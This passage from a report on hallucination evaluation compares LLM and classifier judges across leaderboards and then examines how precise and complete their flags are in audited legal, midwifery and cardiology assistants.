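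| Mistral-Small-24B | 17.0% (9=) | 3.1% (7) |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 20.5% (11) | 4.6% (10) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.4% (12) | 5.4% (12) |

The two rankings agree fairly well. They put the same six models in the top half and the same model last, and they order 8 of the 66 pairs differently, where a random order would differ on about 33. Five of the 8 pairs involve models that FaithJudge separates by no more than 5 responses out of 511, so either order could be right. Counting only FaithJudge's verdicts on summaries also gives 8 differences. A ranking can stay much the same when the judge changes, even when one judge is a small classifier with a high miss rate and the other is an LLM judge with human examples.

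FaithJudge and HHEM agree less on a different selection of models. Tamber and colleagues later published FaithJudge rates for twelve models, some of them new. The ranking by these rates and the August 2025 HHEM leaderboard put 21 or 24 of the 66 pairs of models in opposite order, depending on which version of Gemini-2.5-Pro is included. Nine of those pairs include DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-0528, which FaithJudge ranks third, with a rate of 9.8%, and HHEM ranks last, with 7.7%.

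The reason for this difference is unclear. R1-0528's summaries on Vectara's leaderboard averaged 139 words, compared with 71 to 98 for the other eleven models, and length alone can raise the measured hallucination rate. FaithJudge's rate also includes two tasks besides summarising, and R1-0528 may be better at those. Human labels for about a hundred of its summaries would show whether HHEM was right.

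The claim that reasoning makes summaries less faithful needs support from more than one judge. When Vectara launched its new leaderboard, it noted that several reasoning models, including GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1, had hallucination rates above 10%, which readers might take as evidence for the claim. But FaithJudge's later list has two reasoning models, Gemini-2.5-Pro and R1-0528, in its top three. The two lists don't directly contradict each other, because they differ in articles, tasks and model versions.

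### One judge or several

Other leaderboards use LLM judges without human examples. Galileo, which sells AI evaluation tools, uses GPT-4o for its Hallucination Index. According to *Models Ranked for Hallucinations*, the index gives each model a document and a request for particular information from it. The medium-length tests use passages of 5,000 to 25,000 tokens, and the long ones use 40,000 to 100,000. Galileo's ChainPoll tool then prompts GPT-4o several times to reason step by step about whether the document directly supports the response. The index averages the scores at each length and then across lengths.

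Asking GPT-4o the same question repeatedly reduces random variation in its verdicts, but can't correct a mistake it makes every time. FACTS Grounding uses three judges from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude-3.5-Sonnet and Gemini-1.5-Pro) partly for this reason and partly to limit the effect of any judge favouring its own responses. If the three scores are averaged with equal weight, one judge's favouritism has a third of the effect it would have if that judge were used alone.

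Tamber and colleagues tested whether several judges are more accurate than one. They gave the FaithJudge prompt to three language models and took a majority vote. The table gives balanced accuracy, with benign and questionable summaries in FaithBench counted as inconsistent.

| Test set | o3-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash | Llama-4-Maverick | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth data-to-text | 85.1% | 84.0% | 80.6% | 85.8% |
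| RAGTruth questions | 85.4% | 84.2% | 81.2% | 83.8% |
| RAGTruth summaries | 84.9% | 82.7% | 83.7% | 88.0% |
| FaithBench summaries | 77.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% | 79.1% |

The vote averages 84.2%, one point more than o3-mini alone, but needs three times as many verdicts. In an earlier test on FaithBench, a vote that combined o3-mini with older and weaker models scored 80.2%, while o3-mini alone scored 84.0%. A single judge was kept to save money.

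The same three models also graded one another, which allows a small test for favouritism. Each cell shows how many of a model's 511 responses the judge flagged.

| Judge | Gemini-2.0-Flash's responses | o3-mini's responses | Llama-4-Maverick's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 31 | 29 | 72 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 64 | 105 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 71 | 94 | 110 |

No judge ranked itself first. Gemini flagged two more of its own responses than of o3-mini's, although both other judges rated Gemini better than o3-mini. All three judges ranked Llama-4-Maverick last, but Llama-4-Maverick flagged only 16 more of its own responses than of o3-mini's, compared with gaps of 41 and 43 for the other judges. It might be slightly lenient towards itself, or it might just be a less accurate judge, since errors shrink the measured gaps between models. The counts don't show which, because these responses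 have no human labels.

Galileo's index gives a little more evidence against strong favouritism. Bao and colleagues report that the index, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, ranked Claude-3.5-Sonnet as the best proprietary model. The human labels in FaithBench put Claude-3.5-Sonnet tied for third among ten models on unwanted hallucinations and seventh on all kinds, but the index tests a different task on much longer documents. None of these comparisons systematically tests whether a judge favours other models from the same company.

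Changing the judge affected the hallucination rates much more than the models' ranking. Gemini-2.0-Flash's rate was 6% when it judged itself and 14% when Llama-4-Maverick judged it, yet the only change in the ranking came from a difference of two responses. This is a much easier test of whether rankings are stable than a leaderboard with 25 models within 1.3 points of each other, because it includes only three models and one is clearly worse than the others.

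### What a low rate rewards

A program that copied sentences from the article would have a hallucination rate close to zero with any accurate judge. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their leaderboards measure faithfulness, not summary quality. The 20% limit in Vectara's new prompt stops a model from returning the whole article, but the model could still return the first fifth. Copying may also help a model's score because judges often miss errors in text that shares most of its wording with the source.

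Short summaries also have an advantage because they contain fewer claims that could be wrong. On the August 2025 leaderboard, Gemma-3-12B had a hallucination rate of 2.8% and Claude-4-Sonnet had a rate of 4.5%. Gemma's summaries averaged 70 words and Claude's 116, so both models had about four flagged summaries per 10,000 words. Neither measure is obviously right, because a user who needs a few lines cares about the rate per summary, while one who needs a detailed account cares about how often errors occur in a given amount of text.

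Short summaries don't always score well. Google's Flan-T5-large, an older and much weaker model, wrote the shortest summaries on the leaderboard, averaging 21 words, and HHEM flagged 18.3% of them. But among models of similar quality, developers could lower a model's hallucination rate by training it to write less, and no judge in these comparisons penalises a summary for omitting the article's main point.

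Refusals affect the two Vectara leaderboards differently. On the original one, a model gained nothing by refusing a difficult document, because Vectara then dropped that document for every model. On the new one, Vectara drops the document only for the model that refused it. Suppose a model summarises 95% of the articles, just enough for Vectara's top-25 chart, and has a measured hallucination rate of 3.3%. If it had summarised the rest and HHEM had flagged all of those summaries, its rate would have been 8.1%. This is the worst case, but the 4.8-point difference is larger than most gaps between neighbouring models, so any comparison should include the answer rate as well as the hallucination rate.

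FaithJudge's leaderboard, by contrast, counts invalid responses as hallucinations, such as those that fail to summarise the article in any meaningful way. A model that declines to summarise a garbled article would therefore do better on Vectara's new leaderboard than on FaithJudge's, even if both judges gave the same verdict on every summary it wrote.

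## Audits of working systems: what happens when flagged answers are checked

A developer who builds a judge into a product acts on each flag by blocking the answer, rewriting it or sending it to a reviewer, whereas a leaderboard uses only the total number of flags. Precision, the share of flags that are right, therefore matters more to the developer than the measured hallucination rate. Several teams have checked flagged answers from real or nearly finished applications, and often found that at least half of the flags were wrong.

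### Why precision falls when hallucinations are rare

Precision depends on how common hallucinations are as well as on the judge. With *p* for the share of responses that are unsupported, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate,

precision / (1 − precision) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *m*)/*f*.

The left side is the number of correct flags for each incorrect one. The last factor is how many times more likely the judge is to flag an unsupported response than a supported one. Only this factor depends on the judge.

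*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a Llama-2-13B classifier trained on RAGTruth. It flagged 916 of the 2,700 test responses as unsupported, and 740 of those flags matched the human labels. It missed another 203 unsupported responses. In total, it flagged 78% of the unsupported responses and 10% of the supported ones. The table shows what its precision would be if hallucinations were rarer and its error rates stayed the same.

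| Share of responses unsupported | Precision |
|---|---|
| 35% (RAGTruth, measured) | 81% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 2% | 14% |
| 1% | 7% |

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports the same effect for a detector unrelated to hallucinations. Its precision averaged 95.5% on two datasets in which 100% and 82% of the items belonged to the class it detects. On a third dataset, in which only 10.5% of the items did, its precision was 18.3%, compared with the formula's prediction of 17.7%.

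*HALLMARK* (2026) calculates that if 2% of references are fake, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags are correct. This implies that GPT-5.1 is only about twice as likely to flag a fake reference as a real one. If 1% to 2% of references are fake, even the best tool tested would raise four or five false alarms for each fake it caught.

Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HalluPeer*, directly measured precision where hallucinations are rare, using human-written peer reviews of scientific papers. A "hallucination" here is a reviewer's claim that the paper doesn't support. For example, one reviewer asked why a threshold was 0.5 when the paper had set it to 0.2. Two experts compared 1,161 reviews with the papers, without seeing any classifier's output, and found 20 hallucinations (1.7%).

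A 32-billion-parameter classifier, trained on reviews with deliberately inserted errors, flagged all 20 real reviews that contained errors but also 252 that did not, for a precision of 7%. Its precision had been 87% on a synthetic test set in which about half of the reviews contained errors. Errors were rarer in the real reviews, which alone would have reduced precision to about 10%. The rest of the drop came from a higher false-alarm rate, 22% on the real reviews compared with about 13% on the synthetic set.

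Claude Opus 4.7, used as an LLM judge, flagged only 20 of the same reviews and was right about 17. High precision is therefore possible when hallucinations are rare, but only with a very low false-alarm rate, here 0.3%. A classifier with low precision can still be useful. The trained classifier reduced the number of reviews an expert would have to read from 1,161 to 272 without losing any of the known hallucinations, which could be worthwhile if the consequences of a miss are serious.

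### HHEM on a legal chatbot

The most direct evidence on small classifiers comes from a chatbot that advises consumers in India on their legal rights. *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) tested two small trained classifiers, HHEM 2.1 and LettuceDetect, on 115 conversations between the chatbot and legal experts. The experts labelled the hallucinations, and language-technology researchers then checked each flag and listed what the classifiers had missed.

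| Judge | Kind | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM 2.1 | Trained classifier | 28% | 98% |
| LettuceDetect | Trained classifier | 31% | 97% |
| HalluDetect with GPT-4o-mini | LLM judge | 54% | 94% |

The conversations contained about four hallucinations each, over an average of seven turns, so low prevalence can't explain these results. Many of the false alarms were on sentences that make no claim about the law, such as an offer to draft a complaint letter or a question about what evidence the user has. The retrieved legal documents don't contain such sentences, so a classifier that checks the sentences against those documents finds no support. HalluDetect, the team's own system, has a second step that scores the severity of each suspected hallucination and discards the minor ones.

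By contrast, HHEM-2.1-Open passed almost all of FaithBench's summaries, so a developer who chose a classifier for its behaviour on summaries could see very different behaviour in a chat product. The recall figures may be somewhat too high because the annotators used HalluDetect's output when labelling the conversations, so the labels may omit hallucinations it missed. This could also favour HalluDetect in the comparison.

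### The Zanzibar midwifery assistant

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) evaluated a medical assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. The assistant runs offline on an Android device and draws its answers from 87 guideline documents. The planned field test didn't take place, so the results come from test questions, not from nurses using the system.

Ren tested three language models with three prompts each. Every combination received the same 2,989 questions, along with the most relevant guideline passages. Lynx-70B, a trained hallucination classifier from Patronus AI, then graded each answer as pass or fail. Lynx has more than 600 times as many parameters as HHEM-2.1-Open, so a small classifier wouldn't necessarily make the same errors.

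GPT-5 reread every failed answer and classified it by its main problem. Answers that contradicted the passages or added unsupported information counted as genuine hallucinations. Omissions and refusals didn't, because leaving something out or telling the nurse to see a doctor doesn't involve making anything up. The table shows three of the nine combinations.

| Model and prompt | Genuine | Omission or refusal | Share genuine |
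|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, original prompt | 79 | 90 | 47% |
| Gemma 4, revised prompt | 99 | 33 | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, revised prompt | 111 | 8 | 93% |

The revised prompt instructed Gemma 4 to give practical guidance before referring the patient to a doctor. The model then refused less often and added more unsupported material, so a larger share of Lynx's flags were correct, although Lynx hadn't changed.

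Ren puts Lynx's precision at 36% to 57%, but the published counts imply 47% to 93% across the nine combinations. The counts leave out flags that GPT-5 couldn't classify, but that group would have to be large to explain the difference, and Ren describes it as small. The safest conclusion is that Lynx often mistook unhelpful answers for unfaithful ones, at a rate that depended on the model being graded.

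GPT-5 is itself an LLM judge, and no clinician reviewed its sorting. Sixteen of the contradictions it confirmed came from the guidelines themselves, because two retrieved passages disagreed. For example, the active phase of labour starts at a cervical dilatation of 4 cm in one World Health Organization document and 5 cm in another, so an answer that follows either one contradicts the other.

### The cardiology guidelines

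In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) studied a system that answers questions about European cardiology guidelines, and people checked its flags. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory. GPT-4.1-mini, prompted as an LLM judge, then split each answer into claims and compared each claim with five retrieved guideline passages. If it found a contradiction, GPT-5.4 rewrote the claim.

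The judge flagged 606 claims on the first pass, counting repeats across three runs and four versions of the retrieval step. The researchers reviewed all of them by hand.

| Result of the review | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination: contradicts the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| Judge's error: consistent with the guideline | 235 | 39% |
| Correct according to another source, not contradicted by the guideline | 50 | 8% |
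| Follows a different edition of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

The precision of 47% is based on a strict definition of a correct flag. Claims taken from an old edition contradict the source document, so a judge of faithfulness should flag them. Counting those flags as correct would raise precision to 53%, and also counting flags on claims that rely on another source would raise it to 61%.

One clinician confirmed the true hallucinations but didn't review the 235 flags that the researchers had classified as the judge's errors. GPT-5.4, used as a second judge, agreed with the original flag in 113 of those cases. Some of the 113 may be real contradictions that the researchers missed, or the two models may make similar mistakes.

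The 606 flags concern 160 distinct claims. Masimov and colleagues checked whether a claim was more likely to be a true hallucination if the judge had flagged it in several versions of the retrieval step.

| Versions in which the judge flagged the claim | Distinct claims | True hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| One | 50 | 13 (26%) |
| Two | 35 | 8 (23%) |
| Three | 20 | 7 (35%) |
| All four | 55 | 31 (56%) |

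A claim flagged in all four versions was about twice as likely to be a true hallucination as one flagged in a single version, but two or three flags predicted hallucination little better than one. The judge was still wrong about 18 of the 55 claims flagged in all four versions. Every version used the same judge, so it could repeat a mistake when it saw similar passages.

Wrong flags also introduced errors, because the system acted on them. Of the 75 distinct claims that the judge wrongly flagged, GPT-5.4 turned 15 from correct to wrong when it rewrote them. A system that only showed the flags to a reader would not have introduced these errors.

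### Five judges and no expert

Without human review, even a large disagreement between judges can't show which of them is right. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), DeShong, Kannan and colleagues trained two small language models to coach dental hygiene students and had five LLM judges grade the models' responses to 200 invented scenarios. The share of responses flagged ranged from 3.5% to 21.5% for one model and from 4.5% to 39% for the other, depending on the judge.

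GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest flag rate for both models. The other four judges all disagreed with 39 of its 121 flags, so it may have flagged too much or found hallucinations the others missed. On the second model's responses, GPT-6.1 Sol raised 78 flags and Granite-4.2-30B raised only 9. The two therefore disagreed on at least 69 of the 200 responses, so at least one of them was wrong on 35 or more. DeShong and colleagues propose that dental hygiene experts review the disputed flags, but none has done so yet.

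### What a review of flags leaves out

Reviewing only the flagged answers measures a classifier's precision, but not its miss rate. Suppose a classifier flags 60 of 1,000 answers and reviewers confirm 30 of the flags. Its precision is 50%, and at least 3% of all the answers contain hallucinations. The other 940 answers were not reviewed, so they could contain no hallucinations or hundreds.

*K-FinHallu* (2026) estimates the hallucination rate of a Korean financial service from flagged answers alone, although people, not a classifier, flagged them. Human assessors marked 960 of 2,265 answers as errors of some kind. Experts inspected 434 of these and found hallucinations in 224, or 51.6%. Applying that share to all 960 gives an overall hallucination rate of 21.9%, assuming the other 1,305 answers had none. If 5% of those had hallucinations, the rate would be about 25%. The assumption would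 be riskier with a classifier in place of the assessors, because nobody would have read the answers that passed.

Reviewers can address this by also checking a random sample of the passed answers, but when hallucinations are rare, a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. If they check 100 of the 940 passed answers in the example and find nothing wrong, the judge could still have missed up to about 28 hallucinations, at 95% confidence. Since it caught 30, its miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 48%.

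Masimov and colleagues sampled 100 of the claims that their judge had passed. A clinician reviewed them without seeing the verdicts and found that five were clinically wrong. The sample deliberately included all 11 claims that the second judge had disputed. Three of those were wrong, compared with two of the other 89. After correcting for this oversampling, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of the passed claims were wrong, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 6.7%.

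The judge passed 14,274 claims, so even that small share could mean about 450 missed errors, more than the 284 it caught. The interval for missed errors runs from 95 to 963, so the judge could have caught anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters of all errors. The clinician judged whether each claim was medically correct, not whether the guideline supported it, so these figures only approximate the miss rate for faithfulness.

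In the Zanzibar study, checking the answers that Lynx had passed reversed the ranking of the models. For each combination of model and prompt, Ren had GPT-5 regrade 50 of these answers and used the results to estimate how many hallucinations Lynx had missed. Qwen3.5-397B with the longest prompt had the lowest rate of confirmed hallucinations (1.0%) but the highest estimated rate once misses were included (96%). For the estimate to be that high, GPT-5 must have failed about 48 of the 50 passed answers.

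Ren argues that the 96% figure reflects answer length, because Qwen wrote long answers containing sound medical advice that wasn't in the three passages provided. GPT-5 may also be too strict. On a different set of medical answers, it judged responses to meet physicians' criteria about 19 percentage points less often than physicians did. But Ren's rules count any clinical claim beyond the passages as an unsupported addition, so Lynx may have missed most of these additions. Anyone who samples passed answers has to decide first whether true additions count as hallucinations, since in this case that decision could move the rate from about 1% to nearly 100%.
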